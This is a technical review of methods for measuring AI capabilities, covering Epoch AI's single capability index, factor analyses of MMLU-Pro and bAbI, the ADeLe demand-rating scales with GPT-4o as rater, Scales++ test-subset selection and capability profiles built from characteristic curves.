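Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the current version, which gives a range of plausible values for each model. Epoch sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has the steeper slope. It therefore separates models near that difficulty more sharply, though it covers a narrower range of ability. A model at 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%.

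The single number fits the data fairly well. This index explained an average of 81% of the variance on benchmarks with more than 40 scores and 71% on those with more than 25, although the software had already used these scores in the fit. A better test is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. The index explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks that had enough data.

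The Rosetta Stone team used one number per model for simplicity, and does not believe that it fully describes a model. The prediction errors show some of what it misses. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests programming, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which includes images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Epoch AI now also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and warns that a highly specialised model may get a low general score despite being very capable in its own field.

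The team used benchmark averages because it lacked instance-level results. It considers refitting the model to individual questions a promising next step, since splitting a benchmark in two would then no longer double its weight. Individual results would also help test the assumption of a single scale, because they would show whether two AI models with the same average had passed the same questions.

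### Factors inside MMLU-Pro and bAbI

With a score for every instance, researchers can look for factors inside a single benchmark. The OpenEval team did this for MMLU-Pro in *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*. They kept the top four factors and rotated them so that each instance would depend mainly on one or two. They then gave GPT-5 the 100 instances with the largest loadings on each factor, asked it to suggest a label, and revised the labels by hand:

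| Factor | Label | Typical question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Formal, quantitative modelling in several steps | Find the voltage a transformer needs under a given load |
| 2 | Recall of specialist facts and simple reasoning | Which instruments of control does the US Federal Reserve use? |
| 3 | Understanding and explaining concepts | What does "hypothesis testing" mean? |
| 4 | Applied synthesis and judging cases | How could a price cut reduce the quantity people demand? |

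The factors do not follow the benchmark's subject labels. Two physics questions can have quite different loadings, so a breakdown by subject would mix them together.

To check the labels, the team compared models' scores on the four groups of instances with their scores on two other benchmarks. It expected factor 1 to correlate with both GPQA and Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad mathematics problems, and factor 4 to correlate more strongly with GPQA than with Omni-MATH. The results broadly matched this, and factors 2 and 3 had weaker correlations with both benchmarks. The team calls this descriptive evidence, which seems right. The check supports a difference between formal reasoning and other skills better than it supports all four labels. Finding four factors also doesn't rule out a strong general factor, because rotation can spread a general component across several factors.

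A similar analysis of bAbI Task 15 shows how badly a label could mislead. This older test is supposed to measure basic deduction. One instance says, among other things, that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, and asks what Emily is afraid of. The answer is "mouse". The team extracted three factors from models' scores and grouped instances with similar loadings. Three clear clusters appeared, with these numbers of instances for each correct answer:

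| | Wolf | Cat | Mouse | Sheep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster 0 | 6 | 221 | 225 | 0 |
| Cluster 1 | 326 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Cluster 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 240 |

All but nine instances are in the cluster that goes with their answer word. The deduction required is the same whichever animal is correct, so differences in deductive ability would not produce this pattern. The OpenEval team suggests that some models are biased toward certain animals. A model that tends to answer "wolf", perhaps because wolves are frightening, will do well on cluster 1 without deducing anything. Reading the wrong answers would test this explanation, since a model with this bias should also answer "wolf" when the correct answer is "sheep".

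The statistics can identify instances that models tend to pass or fail together, but not the reason they do. Someone who saw only the three clusters might have concluded that the test measured three kinds of deduction. The factor labels for MMLU-Pro need checking too, for example by seeing whether the instances with the largest loadings on a factor share an answer letter or a format.

### What a large first factor leaves open

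A strong general factor does not prove that models have a single underlying ability. Epoch AI's post on Claudiness contrasts two explanations. In a "deep" world, one ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want versatile models. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. The post takes the Claudiness component as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, since Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

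Psychologists have long had a similar dispute about *g*. Krakauer mentions Godfrey Thomson's 1916 theory that tests correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of small abilities. If there were 100 independent, equally important skills and each test used 70 of them at random, two tests would share 49 skills on average and correlate at about 49/70, or 0.7, even with no general ability. That is close to Epoch's median correlation between benchmarks in different categories.

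The size of the factor also depends on which models the researchers include. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations. When Krakauer subtracted the score expected from each model's release date, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, so general improvement over time explains some of the general factor but not most of it. Many entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard are modified versions of a few base models, so 4,000 entries provide much less independent evidence than 4,000 unrelated models would. If the sample also includes people, no single order of difficulty can represent the results, because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI models. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* therefore tries four skills instead of one.

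The choice of tests matters just as much. If every test requires programming, the first factor will probably be programming ability, even if it is given a more general name. For example, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's evaluations of capabilities relevant to speeding up AI research. Even if a single number summarised those results perfectly, one number might not be enough for medicine or translation.

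The variance that the first factor leaves out can also matter for a particular use. In the invented example with four tests, the first component explains 75% of the variance. The average of algebra and geometry gives a mathematics score, and the average of the other two tests gives a language score. These two scores correlate at 0.67. If they are normally distributed, the model that is better at mathematics is worse at language in about 27% of pairs, so a translation agency that chose between two models by their mathematics scores would pick the worse translator about that often.

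When Hardy and colleagues ranked the models on their leaderboard by the general factor instead of the published average, about 90% of the top tenth stayed there, but only one model stayed in the top 1%. They attribute this to noise in the leaderboard, which is probably part of the reason. But the published average also reflects the specific ability to follow instructions, which depends heavily on how developers tune a model and hardly at all on its size. A user who needs a model to follow instructions closely might do better to consult the score on the instruction-following benchmark than either ranking.

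Finally, factor analysis describes how models differ from one another, not how one model's results differ from test to test. Suppose three models score 50%, 70% and 90% on a mathematics test, and 10%, 20% and 30% on counting objects in pictures. The two tests correlate perfectly, so a single factor explains all the variance. Yet every model scores far lower on counting than on mathematics. Factor analysis removes this difference in its first step, when it subtracts each test's mean. Such differences can be large. In Hardy and colleagues' breakdown of the leaderboard scores, the choice of benchmark accounts for 43% of the variance, compared with 4% for the model's architecture.

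A single scale can reproduce all six of these scores by giving each model one ability and each test a difficulty and a slope. But estimating those values requires results from models that have already taken both tests. A new task has no such estimate of difficulty, and a user can't infer from the ability score alone whether the task is more like the mathematics or more like the counting. Somebody has to examine what the task demands to find out.

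## Rating what each instance demands

ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", is a method for rating what tasks demand on a fixed set of scales. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues introduced it in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, a preprint from March 2025, and *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026. A language model reads each instance and rates how much the instance requires of 18 things, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of the natural sciences. These 18 ratings are the instance's demand profile. They come from the text of the question, so a new question can have a profile before any system has attempted it.

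### Eighteen scales and their levels

| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| Cognitive (11) | Attention and scan; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; conceptualisation, learning and abstraction; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; calibrating knowns and unknowns; mind modelling and social cognition; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatio-physical reasoning |
| Knowledge (5) | Applied sciences (including medicine, law and engineering); formal sciences (including mathematics and computing); natural sciences; social sciences and humanities; everyday knowledge |
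| Other demands (2) | Atypicality; volume |

The cognitive scales come from an older list of capabilities that drew on human psychology, animal cognition and AI. Other researchers had used that list to record whether a workplace task needed each capability. Zhou and colleagues kept the capabilities that apply to text, split some into two or three, and replaced the yes-or-no answer with levels.

Each scale has a rubric, a written guide that defines the demand, describes six levels and gives three examples of each. These are some of the examples for attention and scan:

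| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| 0 (none) | Say whether Madrid is the capital of Spain |
| 1 (very low) | Spot one blue car among red ones |
| 2 (low) | Find every vowel in a short sentence |
| 3 (intermediate) | Find everyone wearing glasses in a casual photo of 15 people |
| 4 (high) | Locate ten blue suitcases in live video of a busy airport |
| 5+ (very high) | Watch four airport video feeds at once for brief, suspicious exchanges |

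The top level is open-ended, so researchers could later add a level 6 or 7 for stronger systems without changing the lower ones. On the knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. Zhou and colleagues want a given level to be about equally hard for people on every scale.

OpenAI's GPT-4o applies the rubrics. Each prompt contains one rubric, one instance, and instructions to reason step by step and finish with a whole number from 0 to 5.

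One question in the battery, the collection of instances that Zhou and colleagues rated, is about a picture 4 cm wide and 6 cm long. Miranda enlarges it in proportion until it is 10 cm wide, and the question asks for the new length, with ten options. (The answer is 15 cm.) It fares as follows on some of the scales:

- Knowledge of formal sciences is 2, according to both GPT-4o and human raters. This is the question's highest rating, so quantitative and logical reasoning can't exceed 2 either.
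- Verbal expression should be 1, since the rubric gives that level to multiple-choice questions even when their options are long and complex.
- Mind modelling should be 0, because the answer doesn't depend on what anyone believes or wants.

In a well-known test from psychology, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the question is where Sally will look for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this might be level 4 for mind modelling and 0 for quantitative reasoning. For a puzzle that begins "if all A are B, some B are C", they suggest 4 for logical reasoning and 0 for mind modelling. A single difficulty rating could easily put the two questions at the same level, although they test different things.

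### Memorised material, bundled steps and multiple choice

Atypicality, volume and a separate measure called unguessability cover things that make an instance easier or harder without changing the thinking it requires.

Atypicality is how unlikely the instance, or one like it, is to have appeared on the internet, in textbooks or in other tests. If the rating is low, a system may have memorised the answer. But GPT-4o can't inspect the training data of the system under test, so its rating is a guess about how familiar the question is and can't establish contamination.

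Volume measures an instance's length and is proportional to the logarithm of the time a fully competent person would need. Suppose a test bundles ten picture enlargements into one instance and gives a point only if all ten answers are right. A system that gets each one right 95% of the time, independently, will earn the point only about 60% of the time. Bundling doesn't make the quantitative reasoning any harder, so without a volume rating the system would look worse at mathematics than it is.

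Zhou and colleagues apply this idea to *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper on puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi. The paper found that reasoning models collapse once a puzzle has enough pieces, and concluded that the models don't really reason. The puzzles' ratings vary widely for volume but stay at roughly 2 to 4 for reasoning, so Zhou and colleagues attribute the collapse mainly to volume. This is plausible, but a rise from 2 to 4 would be large on a scale with six levels, and atypicality, attention and comprehension vary widely too. A profile also pools puzzles of all sizes, so plotting the ratings against the number of pieces would be a better test of the explanation.

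Unguessability is the percentage chance that guessing or following obvious cues will give the wrong answer to an instance. It is 75% for a question with four options, 90% for Miranda's question and close to 100% for a good open question. Zhou and colleagues don't count it among the 18 demands because it describes the format of a question rather than an ability a system needs.

Format can still affect the other ratings. In the attention rubric, a question about who wrote the Queensberry rules of boxing is level 2 with four options and level 3 with eight options and a few extra words. Adding wrong options therefore raises the attention demand as well as the unguessability.

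### Agreement between GPT-4o and people

Five of the paper's authors checked the ratings. For each of the 18 scales, they took 50 instances, including at least three from every level, for a total of 900. Three of the five rated each instance independently. If their ratings differed by two or more levels, they discussed the instance until they agreed. Otherwise, the majority decided. This is a version of the Delphi method for reaching consensus among experts.

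Zhou and colleagues measured agreement with an index called *r*<sub>WG</sub>. It compares the variance *s*² of the ratings for an instance with the variance that random ratings would have on a scale with *A* levels:

$$r_{WG}=1-\frac{s^2}{(A^2-1)/12}$$

The index is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for random ratings, and researchers usually accept values above 0.7. Agreement among the three people averaged 0.83 before they discussed their ratings. In the supplement to the *Nature* version, Zhou and colleagues report an average agreement of 0.86 between the human consensus and GPT-4o, ranging from 0.75 for knowledge of applied sciences to 0.94 for verbal expression and knowledge of natural sciences.

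GPT-4o could average 0.86 without usually giving the same level as people. With six levels, the index's denominator is about 2.92. Two ratings one level apart have a variance of 0.5, which gives an index of 0.83, while two ratings two levels apart give only 0.31. If the index is averaged over instances, as is usual, a rater who was always exactly one level out would score 0.83.

The index can also overstate agreement on scales where most instances have similar levels. If the human ratings were evenly split among 2, 3 and 4, a rater who always answered 3 would score 0.89. Sampling every level reduces this problem, but a rank correlation would be a useful second check. The preprint's main text calls the 0.86 a Spearman rank correlation, but its table and the *Nature* supplement both give it as *r*<sub>WG</sub>.

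Some disagreements were large. For applied sciences, people gave 0 to a question about the results of fertilisation, presumably because biology is a natural science, while GPT-4o gave it 4. The human ratings had faults too. The raters misread some English terms, lacked the expertise for some hard questions, and occasionally couldn't explain their ratings, perhaps because they were tired. They belonged to the team that developed the rubrics, so the check shows that informed people can apply the scales fairly consistently, but outsiders might do worse.

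GPT-4o's ratings are mostly stable when the wording stays the same. After Zhou and colleagues shuffled the answer options of 200 multiple-choice questions, agreement between the new and old ratings averaged 0.92. Everyday knowledge was the exception at 0.74, which corresponds to a typical shift of about 1.2 levels. The order of the options should not affect how much everyday knowledge a question requires, so individual ratings on that scale need caution.

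### What the benchmarks demand

Zhou and colleagues built their battery from 20 benchmarks, mostly from papers at leading AI conferences in 2024. They excluded benchmarks on which models at GPT-4's level scored 75% or more, and took at most 500 instances from each task. After removing instances with apparent faults, they had 16,108 instances from 63 tasks, and therefore 289,944 ratings.

A benchmark also has a demand profile, which shows how many of its instances fall at each level of each scale. Zhou and colleagues use these profiles to look for two faults. A benchmark lacks specificity if it demands a lot besides the capability it is meant to test, and it lacks sensitivity if the demand for that capability hardly varies from instance to instance.

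The Civil Service Examination benchmark lacks specificity. Its builders present it as a test of logical reasoning, but its questions also make considerable demands on every other scale except verbal expression and spatio-physical reasoning. A system could therefore fail for many reasons besides poor logic. The reasoning part of LiveBench, which should test only logical and spatial reasoning, has the same problem.

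Zhou and colleagues say that TempReason, TimeDial and TimeQA lack sensitivity because their demands for reasoning about time cover only a narrow range. If nearly all of a benchmark's instances are at one level, its results can show whether a system copes with that level but not how far above or below it the system's limit is. This example is less convincing than the first because none of the 18 scales measures reasoning about time. The profiles can show that related demands vary little, but some questions might still be much harder than others in a way the scales don't measure.

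Most instances in the battery require no mind modelling or spatial reasoning, and few require much verbal expression, so the battery is a weak basis for conclusions about those capabilities.

In the *Nature* supplement, Zhou and colleagues rated further benchmarks that developers and researchers cite as evidence that language models can or cannot reason:

| Benchmark | Typical reasoning levels | Other prominent demands |
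|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (elementary word problems) | About 1 | None |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Low | None |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 2–3 | Formal knowledge |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | About 3 | Expert knowledge |
| OlymMATH, easy part | About 3, some 4 | Formal knowledge |
| OlymMATH, hard part | Mostly 4 | Formal knowledge |
| USAMO 2025 (olympiad proofs) | 4–5 | Formal knowledge, volume, atypicality |

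These levels help explain why both claims can seem well supported. A small reasoning model that DeepSeek had distilled, meaning trained to imitate a larger one, scored near-perfectly on GSM8K, 61.8% on the easy part of OlymMATH and 13.3% on the hard part. A reader might conclude from the first score alone that the model can reason, or from the last alone that it can't. The ratings suggest instead that its limit is between levels 3 and 4.

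A harder subset of a benchmark may not demand more of every ability. GPQA's Diamond subset demands more knowledge than the full benchmark but slightly less reasoning. A high score on Diamond is therefore mainly evidence of expert knowledge, though developers often cite it as evidence of reasoning.

### Whether the scales are distinct

If two scales always rose and fell together, one would be redundant. Zhou and colleagues computed the rank correlation between every pair of scales across the battery, and most were low or moderate. Two exceeded 0.8, and both involved the scale for conceptualisation, learning and abstraction. That scale correlates strongly with logical reasoning and with the three metacognition scales (identifying relevant information, critical thinking, and calibrating knowns and unknowns).

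The team answers that two scales are redundant only if nobody could write an instance that is high on one and low on the other. A correlation of 0.8 doesn't rule out such instances, and may arise because benchmark builders tend to make questions harder in several ways at once. This is a good defence of the scales as concepts, since applying a simple rule many times, for example, takes careful logic but little abstraction, while guessing the rule behind a few pictures takes abstraction.

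It is a weaker defence of conclusions from this battery. If two demands nearly always rise together, failures on the high-level instances can't show which of them the system couldn't meet. The correlations may also come partly from the rater. GPT-4o gave all 18 ratings, and a general impression that a question is hard could raise every one of them, which psychologists call a halo effect in human raters. The human check can't show whether this happened, because people rated a separate sample for each scale. Having people rate the same instances on every scale would show whether their ratings are as strongly correlated as GPT-4o's.

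The overlap between scales matters little for some purposes. When Zhou and colleagues merged related scales into 11 broader ones, predictions of which instances a model would get right became only slightly less accurate.

### A language model as the rater

GPT-4o rated the questions in the battery and was one of the 15 language models that Zhou and colleagues tested on it. If GPT-4o gives high ratings to questions it is likely to get wrong, the ratings might predict its failures without measuring reasoning or knowledge. More generally, language models may misjudge difficulty in similar ways.

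One partial reply is that the rubrics encode human judgement, because people wrote the descriptions and chose the examples, and GPT-4o only matches instances to them. The agreement with human raters supports this, but those raters checked only 0.3% of the ratings and had trouble with questions outside their expertise. The check is therefore weakest at the highest levels, which matter most for the strongest systems.

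Replacing the rater is a more direct test. Zhou and colleagues repeated the ratings with DeepSeek-V3 and with Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model:

| Rater | Average agreement with people | Lowest agreement on any scale | Success at predicting results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.86 | 0.75 (applied sciences) | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.83 | 0.67 (formal sciences) | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.77 | 0.54 (formal sciences) | 0.80 |

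The last column is the chance that a random right answer gets a higher predicted probability of success than a random wrong one; guessing would give 0.5. (The supplement's text gives Llama's average agreement as 0.74, but the 18 values average 0.77.) GPT-4o was the most predictable of the 15 models whichever model did the rating. This is good evidence against the narrow version of the objection, because if GPT-4o's ratings mostly reflected its own weaknesses, they should predict its results unusually well and another model's ratings should not.

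However, the three raters do not always give the same levels. Each was compared with the human consensus, and two raters could both be close to it, one above and the other below. A company that compares its own tasks with published profiles should therefore use the rater used for those profiles.

Zhou and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to rate each question's overall difficulty from 1 to 5. Predictions from this single rating scored 0.73, well below the 0.84 from the full set of scales. The rubrics therefore add information beyond the model's overall difficulty rating, although 19 numbers would probably predict better than one even if each partly reflected general difficulty.

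In a third test, Zhou and colleagues used the 900 instances that people had rated to measure the correlation between GPT-4o's disagreement with the human consensus and its failure to answer the question. The average correlation was −0.06, which they take as little or no association. But the correlations for single scales range from −0.35 for attention to 0.38 for applied sciences, so positive and negative values cancel in the average. With 50 instances per scale, about one of the 18 correlations should fall outside ±0.28 by chance, but five do. GPT-4o's rating errors are therefore probably related to its failures on some scales.

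GPT-4o also helped to choose the instances by rating the accuracy of each answer key and the clarity of each question. Zhou and colleagues dropped any instance with the lowest rating on any of these checks, which removed 16% of the original collection. A person reviewed 50 of the answer keys that GPT-4o had rated lowest and agreed with the rating in 32% of cases, disagreed in 6% and was uncertain in 62%. Some of those keys may have been right but too hard for GPT-4o to verify, in which case the filter made the battery slightly too easy for it. A filter that used several models, or experts in each subject, would reduce this risk.

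The method isn't strictly circular, because nothing guarantees that systems will fail more often as the ratings rise. Zhou and colleagues tested whether they do, using for each scale the instances where that scale had the highest rating. Success fell as the level rose on every scale except spatio-physical reasoning, for which the battery has few easy instances. Part of the objection remains, because all three raters are language models trained on similar text and may share mistakes. Experts outside the project could check for these by rating the hardest instances in their own fields.

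### Choosing small test sets with Scales++

Demand ratings can also make testing cheaper. Bean, Seedat and colleagues (2025), in *Scales++*, used them to pick a small part of a benchmark from which to estimate a system's score on the whole. Earlier methods choose instances by looking at which ones hundreds of previous models got right, so they can't help with a new benchmark. Scales++ needs only the questions:

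1. GPT-4o rates every instance on the 16 cognitive and knowledge scales.
2. A clustering algorithm groups instances with similar ratings, and the evaluator tests the system on one typical instance from each group.
3. One estimate of the full score is the average of these results, weighted by the size of each group.
4. A second estimate uses the same results to work out how success falls as each demand rises, and then predicts the result on every instance that the system didn't attempt.
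5. The final estimate is a weighted average of the two.

Bean and colleagues tested this on the six benchmarks of the original Open LLM Leaderboard, which have 28,659 instances, with 95 models. The table gives the average error in percentage points for Scales++, for random choice and for gp-IRT, a method based on item response theory that needs results from earlier models:

| Instances tested | Random choice | gp-IRT | Scales++ |
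|---|---|---|---|
| About 72 (0.25%) | 4.2 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| About 143 (0.5%) | 2.7 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| About 287 (1%) | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| About 573 (2%) | 1.4 | 2.5 | 1.4 |

Scales++ is clearly better than random choice only for the smallest test set, and even there the one-point gain is only about twice its standard error. With 143 or more instances, the two are about equal, although Scales++ still does better than gp-IRT.

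Random choice also needs no ratings. Rating the whole leaderboard takes 16 calls to GPT-4o per instance, or about 459,000 calls in total. An evaluator could skip the ratings and test each system on 143 random instances rather than 72 chosen ones, which would give a smaller error (2.7 points rather than 3.2). If all calls cost the same, as Bean and colleagues assume, this would be cheaper for anyone testing fewer than about 6,400 systems. They also built a lighter version of their method, in which a small neural network predicts the ratings. This version can rate the whole leaderboard in under 20 minutes, and its error on 143 instances was 2.4 points.

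The results on Humanity's Last Exam are more favourable to Scales++. In a 2026 revision, Bean and colleagues tested six recent models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7. With 1% of the questions, or about 25, the error was 3.5 points for Scales++ and 5.3 for questions chosen at random. With 2%, the errors were closer, at 2.9 and 3.2 points.

Many of these questions are too hard for GPT-4o, so its ratings can be useful even for tasks it can't do. The result doesn't prove that the levels are accurate, though. Part of the gain may come from the knowledge scales, which would spread the chosen questions across subjects even if GPT-4o misjudged how hard they were. Comparing Scales++ with a random sample balanced by subject would show how much the levels contribute.

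## From annotated results to a capability profile

Zhou and colleagues build a system's capability profile by combining the demand ratings of each instance in the ADeLe battery with the system's score on that instance. The profile has one level for each of the 18 scales. The calculation uses no other system's results, so the levels stay the same when other systems are added to the comparison, unlike abilities from item response theory.

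### From scored instances to a level

The calculation takes one scale at a time:

1. Choose a scale, such as knowledge of the natural sciences.
2. Keep only the instances on which no other demand has a higher rating.
3. Group these instances by their level on the chosen scale, and compute the share that the system got right at each level.
4. Fit a falling S-shaped curve to these shares. This is the system's characteristic curve for the scale.
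5. Find the demand level at which the curve crosses 50%.

A level of 4 therefore means that the system should get about half of the level-4 instances right, not that it has mastered them.

The filter in step 2 is meant to ensure that failures come from the chosen demand. One medical question in the battery, about a 58-year-old man, is rated 2 for identifying relevant information and 5 for applied sciences. A system that fails it probably lacks medical knowledge, so the question doesn't count towards the curve for identifying relevant information. A stricter filter would keep only instances with a single demand, but very few exist. Testing every combination of demands is also impractical, since 18 scales with six levels allow about 100 trillion.

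If an instance's highest rating is tied between two scales, it counts on both. The *Nature* supplement allows such ties, although the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0* web page says the other demands must be lower. Figures in the ADeLe Team's technical blog imply that each instance contributes to about three curves on average, so a single failure can lower the levels on several scales.

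The curve is a logistic function with two parameters. The probability of success at demand level *d* is

$$P(d)=\frac{1}{1+e^{a(d-\theta)}}$$

Here θ is the demand level at which the system succeeds half the time, and *a* is how steeply success falls as demand rises. The formula resembles the one in item response theory, except that its curve describes one system across many instances rather than one instance across many systems.

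Zhou and colleagues made three further choices that affect the result:

- Every demand level has the same weight in the fit, however many instances it contains, except that levels with fewer than 100 instances count for proportionally less.
- The fit includes an invented data point, or anchor, with zero success at level 20. It has as much weight as all the real levels together. It hardly affects a curve that already falls steeply, but it forces a nearly flat one to come down eventually.
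- The published level is the area under the curve to the right of zero, which for this function is ln(1 + *e*<sup>*a*θ</sup>)/*a*. This can't be negative, unlike θ, which can fall below zero for a very weak system.

The area and the 50% point are nearly the same when the curve is steep. For example, if θ is 4.3 and *a* is 1, the area is 4.31. The two can differ a lot when the curve is flat. If θ is 2 and *a* is 0.3, the area is about 3.5, so a reader who mistook the published level for the 50% point would overrate the system by about a level and a half.

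### Llama 3.1 405B on natural sciences

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the method with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. On 3,785 instances, natural-science knowledge is the highest demand or ties for it. The model got 62% of them right, and its level came out at 4.3. The table shows how many of these instances there are at each level, and the success rates that a curve centred on 4.3 would give with an illustrative slope of 1:

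| Level | Instances | Success with a slope of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57 | 91% |
| 3 | 663 | 79% |
| 4 | 2,366 | 57% |
| 5 | 699 | 33% |

These rates would give an average of 57%, so the illustration is a little too pessimistic about the real model.

The main advantage of a capability level over an average is that it doesn't depend on the share of instances at each difficulty level. Suppose an evaluator repeats the 699 hardest instances 500 times. Almost the whole test is then at level 5, and the model's average falls from 62% to below 40%. But its success rate at each level doesn't change, and each level still has the same weight, so the curve stays the same and the model's level is still 4.3.

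Zhou and colleagues overstate when they describe a model's level as invariant to the distribution of tasks. The level depends on which instances are at each demand level, though not on how many. If someone replaced the level-5 instances with chemistry problems that GPT-4o also rated 5 but that were easier for the model, the model's level would rise. The *Nature* supplement says that the filter makes the results depend on how demands occur together in the battery, and that this may lead to poor calibration.

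### Levels and radar charts

Developers often publish radar charts, which look like capability profiles but usually plot average accuracy on each topic. A system may score 70% on logic and 50% on metacognition only because the logic questions were easier, and a different set of questions could reverse the order.

*Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives each of 15 current model services a "foundational profile" made up of seven benchmark scores. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 97.6 for information selection, tested by finding repeated items in long texts, and 67.1 for context integration, tested by multiple-choice questions about long documents. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 84.7 for information selection, so GPT-5.6 Sol does better on that test. But because GPT-5.6 Sol's two scores come from different tests, we can't conclude from them that it is better at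 selecting information than at integrating it.

ADeLe levels only partly solve this problem. They account for how demanding each instance is, but levels on two scales are comparable only if a 4 means the same on both. The rubrics are designed to ensure this, but Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, point out that nobody has calibrated the scales against one another. They propose defining each level by the share of the world's population that could answer correctly. If that share fell tenfold with each level, 10% of people would succeed at level 1 and 1% at level 2.

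Romero and colleagues took results from school and reasoning tests and asked a language model to estimate how the world's population would have done on them. After recalibration, AI models' levels relative to people's were higher for knowledge than on the other scales. That is plausible, but it depends on a language model's guess about billions of people who never took the tests. Until calibration improves, comparing two systems on the same scale is safer than comparing one system's levels across different scales.

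### What the 15 profiles showed

Zhou and colleagues profiled six OpenAI models from Babbage-002 to o1, five Llama models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, and four small Qwen models that DeepSeek had distilled from its R1 reasoning model. The profiles differ in ways that an overall average would hide:

- **Size.** Knowledge levels depend mainly on size. They are high for very large models and lower for small and distilled ones. In both families of known size, however, going from the second-largest model to the largest brought only a small gain on nearly every scale.
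- **Reasoning models.** These models did clearly better on logical and quantitative reasoning. They also did better on identifying relevant information and on mind modelling, where the other models mostly levelled off at around 4.
- **Distillation.** Even the distilled model with 7 billion parameters kept these gains. Distillation worked less well for spatio-physical reasoning, which may need size as well as long reasoning.

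The results on size are the most convincing, because they compare models within a family. A comparison between Llama and the distilled models also involves different base models and training, so it can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

The curves also differ in shape. Those for attention and for calibrating knowns and unknowns are steep, so a system's level predicts well which of those instances it will pass. Curves for knowledge of the social sciences are flatter. This makes sense if success on a history question depends more on whether the model happens to have learned a particular fact than on how advanced the fact is.

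A full profile requires answers to all 16,108 instances, but a smaller set gives nearly the same result. Zhou and colleagues found groups of instances with very similar ratings and randomly removed 90% of those. The remaining 6,179 instances form ADeLe-Light, which they suggest for costly systems or for checks during development. *SkillEval* (2026) needs far fewer answers from each new model because it uses data from 3,048 other language models to estimate how skills relate to questions. It was then used to profile 200 new models. After each model answered 100 questions chosen to suit it, the skill estimates had an average correlation of 0.53 with those from all 7,618 available answers. With questions chosen at random, the correlation was 0.45. These profiles are rough, and they depend on the models that supplied the training data.

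### Profiles of newer models

The strongest of the 15 models, o1, dates from 2024. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, a post from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, extends the analysis to 21 models. It merges the 18 scales into ten groups and plots the best level reached against release date. Progress is roughly linear in nearly every group, with no sign of a plateau. The best models are now above level 5 in all ten groups.

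The post also adds a human baseline, built from 183 questions from TIMSS, an international school test, and the share of 13- and 14-year-olds who answered each one correctly. The baseline is a hypothetical student who gets a question right whenever at least 20% of real students did, which roughly represents someone in the top fifth. Language models surpassed this student between mid-2023 and mid-2024 on all seven groups of scales where the comparison was possible. The post uses these real test results instead of the world-population estimates of Romero and colleagues, which it describes as too fragile for now.

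The post's reading of the volume scale is less well supported. A level-5 instance should take a competent person at least 16 hours, so a model above level 5 should complete such work about half the time. But the filtered battery is weak evidence about work of that length, because it has only 48 instances at that level, all text questions from existing benchmarks. The 21 models also don't include any Claude models, so the true frontier may be higher than the post shows.

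### Measurement layouts

ADeLe estimates each capability level separately and leaves out instances on which another demand is higher. John Burden and colleagues had earlier proposed measurement layouts, which estimate all of a system's capabilities together. A layout is a statistical model of how capabilities and demands produce success. Bayesian inference then finds which capability levels would make the observed successes and failures likely. This gives a range of plausible values for each capability, and the range widens when the data are scarce or ambiguous. Zhou and colleagues note that the earlier work covered narrower profiles, such as navigation and vision, and needed experts to write the models and annotate the tests.

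Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, adapted the method to a large battery with automatic ratings. Write *c*<sub>k</sub> for the system's level on capability *k* and *D*<sub>jk</sub> for how much of it instance *j* demands. The margin is how far the system exceeds the demand:

$$m_{jk}=c_k-D_{jk}$$

The next question is how several margins combine. Suppose an instance makes two demands, and the system exceeds one by 3 but falls short of the other by 1. If strengths offset weaknesses fully, the model should use the mean margin, which is 1. If the weakest capability decides, it should use −1. Prunty and colleagues use a rule that lies in between:

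$$z_j=\alpha-\frac{1}{\tau}\ln\left(\frac{1}{K_j}\sum_k e^{-\tau m_{jk}}\right),\qquad P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z_j}}$$

The sum covers the *K*<sub>j</sub> capabilities that the instance requires, and α is a constant. As τ approaches zero, the rule approaches the mean margin, and as τ grows, it approaches the weakest margin. With α = 0, the chance of success in the example is 73% under the mean, 42% with τ = 1, and 27% if only the weakest capability counts.

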